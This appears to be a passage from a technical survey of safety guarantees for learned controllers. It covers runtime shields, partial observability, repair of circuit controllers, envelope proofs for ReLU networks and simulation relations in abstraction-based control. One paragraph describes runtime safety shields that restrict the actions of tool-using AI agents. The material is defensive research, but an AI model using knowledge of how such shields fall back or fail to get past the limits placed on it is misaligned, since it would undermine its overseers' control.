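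The shield is as vulnerable to wrong observations as the network is. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something the model excludes, the shield guarantees nothing from then on, much like a program whose precondition has failed.

If the sensors reveal only part of the state, the shield can track every state the robot might be in, as in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025). After each action, the shield follows all possible transitions from the current set of states and keeps the resulting states that fit the new observation. It permits only actions that are safe from every state in the set. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The guarantee fails if the real system can make a transition that is missing from the model.

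The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states. For a maze with hidden traps and only 401 states, computing a single shield timed out. Carr and colleagues divided the maze into regions, computed a shield for each and combined them, which took 27 minutes.

A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. When no action meets the required level of safety, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits the least unsafe ones, so the required level no longer holds. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) deals with AI agents that can always halt. A shield that always halts the agent is certain to meet the safety requirement, but the paper calls it "safe and useless". The paper's algorithm forbids one action at a time, choosing the one whose removal adds the most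 safety for the least lost autonomy, until the risk is low enough. The resulting shield is safe within the paper's model but not necessarily the least restrictive.

Strict shields can reduce performance. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested two shields on agents that each observe only part of their surroundings. With one shield, the agents reached many of their targets without colliding. The other restricted movement so much that trained agents did only slightly better than agents that chose at random among the permitted moves.

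Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always enforce a limit on the probability of an accident over a whole run without ever interfering with a policy that already respects the limit. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors, with probability 1/2 each, and each corridor offers a safe action and one that always causes an accident. If the limit is 1/2, a policy can take the dangerous action in one corridor but not in both. In either corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. It therefore has to forbid the dangerous action in at least one corridor, which interferes with a policy that takes the dangerous action only there and so respects the limit. Heck and colleagues also point out that the standard probabilistic shields, which judge each action separately, do not guarantee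 any limit for the whole run.

### Networks with a table of exceptions

Some designs make the network simple enough to check in full. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, start with a controller that an algorithm has computed and proved correct. This controller is a table of the permitted actions for each cell of a finite grid, and it can be too large for a small chip. They train a network on the whole table, run it on every cell, and store a correct action for each cell where the network's output is not permitted. The network and the stored exceptions together are correct in every cell.

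This reduced the memory the deployed controllers needed by a factor of about 7,000 on average, and by up to 32,000. It doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the network generalising to untested cells. The method requires extra computation before deployment.

The same idea would repair the stopping robot with a decay of 0.7, which moved off one step early. The robot needs one exception, "stop if the old memory is 0.7 and the reading is quiet". The translation then maps k = 3, 2, 1 and 0 to h = 1, 0.7, 0 and 0 respectively, and the robot refines its rule.

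### Controllers made of circuits

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) work with differentiable weightless controllers, which convert each input number into bits by comparing it with fixed thresholds and then process the bits with small lookup tables. Engineers can train them by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but the result is a Boolean circuit. Its output is constant within each cell of a finite grid of inputs. Because the circuit uses no floating-point multiplication, the deployed version can match the verified one bit for bit. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks, even on a simulated humanoid.

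ReachECO repairs a controller that fails verification. It follows boxes of possible states forward through time until one of them might lead to an accident, then looks for a different action that keeps the system safe. If it finds none, it goes back a step and looks for an earlier change, because a car may already be moving too fast to stop in time. Finally, a solver picks one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, and the method adds these changes to the circuit as a patch. Every cell outside the patch keeps its original action.

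In the main test, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The table gives averages over five trained controllers:

| Repair method | Safety information supplied | Certified safe | Time | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | all states from which a crash is unavoidable | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining a circuit controller on its failures | the same | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
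| Retraining a ReLU network on its failures | the same | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO | only what counts as a crash | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining a ReLU network with a safety reward | the same | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

After the repairs, the average reward in this test rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a second task, another simulated vehicle had no accidents in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. The accident may have been a rare event that the runs missed, or it may never have been possible, since the verifier overestimates what can happen. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification.

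Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. Their guarantees also depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings, so they do not establish refinement in every surrounding program. The controllers they tested have no memory. A recurrent circuit could store its memory in bits, which would suit an exact check, but each added bit would double the number of possible memory values.

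### Training within a safe family

*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) builds safety into training. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it applies a single linear formula in each region of its input space. Sun and Shoukry divide the state space into cells and the possible formulas into groups, then use a model of the machine to find which groups are safe in each cell. During training, the method repeatedly moves the network's weights back to the nearest values that use only safe formulas. It excludes a cell from the permitted starting states if every formula could lead to an accident from there.

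The finished network is therefore always safe with respect to the model. Whether it reaches the goal depends on how well training goes and needs a separate check. Like the circuits, it has no memory and receives the full state.

### Proving that a network stays inside an envelope

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use refinement to verify ordinary ReLU networks. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a program that leaves some choices open and serves as the specification. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations when distance and speed meet certain conditions. Differential dynamic logic is a system for proving facts about programs that control physical processes. A proof in this logic shows that a car that stays within the envelope never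 crashes, however long the journey.

That proof relies on an invariant about distance and speed. A tool uses the envelope to derive a formula for the accelerations permitted in each state. The verifier must then show that the network's output satisfies this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the network refines the envelope and inherits its safety guarantee. The verifier does not have to simulate the network and the car together, because the proof about the envelope already covers the physics.

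Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The controller remembers only its previous advice and has a separate network for each possible piece of previous advice, so checking each network covers the whole controller. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. For an intruder in level flight, and leaving aside the advice that there is no conflict, two of the eight networks passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one example, the previous advice was to climb, the network then advised a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

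In another experiment, an airship controller performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. The method covers only networks without internal memory, and its theorem assumes exact real numbers, so rounding needs a separate argument. The same formula can also run as a shield that replaces any advice outside the envelope, which would be the natural way to use one of the six networks that failed.

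### When the abstract model has to run alongside

VerSAILLE uses the specification only in the proof, while a shield has to run part of it on the robot. Similarly, when engineers design a controller for a simplified model and then transfer it to the real machine, they may or may not have to run part of the model on the machine. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) shows that this depends on the type of simulation relation between the model and the machine.

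The model usually divides the machine's states into cells, which may overlap. The most general type of simulation relation, the alternating simulation relation, requires that for each input to the model, the machine has an input after which its next state lies in at least one cell the model allows next. If cells overlap, that state may also lie in a cell the model does not allow. The controller therefore has to remember the last cell and input, and consult the model at every step to determine which cell to treat as current. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless concretization relation*, warn that the controller may then have to contain the entire model, which typically has millions of states and transitions.

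The alternative relation requires the model to allow every cell that contains the next state. The controller can then use any cell that contains the current state, with no memory of the past. A third type, the feedback refinement relation, also requires the machine and the model to use the same input.

| Relation | What the controller needs at run time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | current state, last cell and input, and the model | memory and computation on the machine |
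| Memoryless concretization | current state | a less precise model |
| Feedback refinement | current cell | the same input throughout each cell |

In an example with five cells, the best plan reaches the goal in at most three steps with an alternating simulation and at most four with the memoryless relation. If no cells overlap, the two relations are equivalent. Calbert, Girard and Jungers also prove a converse, that if a way of connecting the controller works for every controller designed on the model, the corresponding relation must hold.

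The shielded robot has to store k because the latest reading does not determine it. With a decay of 0.9, the shield could instead compute k from the network's memory h, which is 1, 0.9 and 0.81 when k is 3, 2 and 1. The shield would then not need a counter, but the proof would again depend on the network's memory.

### Trusting the small program

With a shield, safety depends only on a few lines of code, the rule they enforce and the sensor. A bug in the code could let any action through, and a rule that overlooks a hazard gives no protection from it. But a proof about the network itself depends just as much on the rule and the sensor. The shield adds only its own code to what people have to trust, and they no longer have to trust the network to obey the rule. For the stopping robot, that code has eight cases, which anyone can check by hand.

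A more serious concern is that the network may come to depend on the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a network behind a post-posed shield, which replaces forbidden actions after the network chooses them. If the network receives the reward for the replacement action, training does not discourage forbidden actions. If it receives a penalty instead, it may learn to avoid them, but nothing guarantees this. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, and it is often the only protection.

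Shields also work only for rules that a program can check before each action. When such a rule exists and a safe action is always available, it is much easier to show that a shield enforces the rule than to prove that a large recurrent network follows it.
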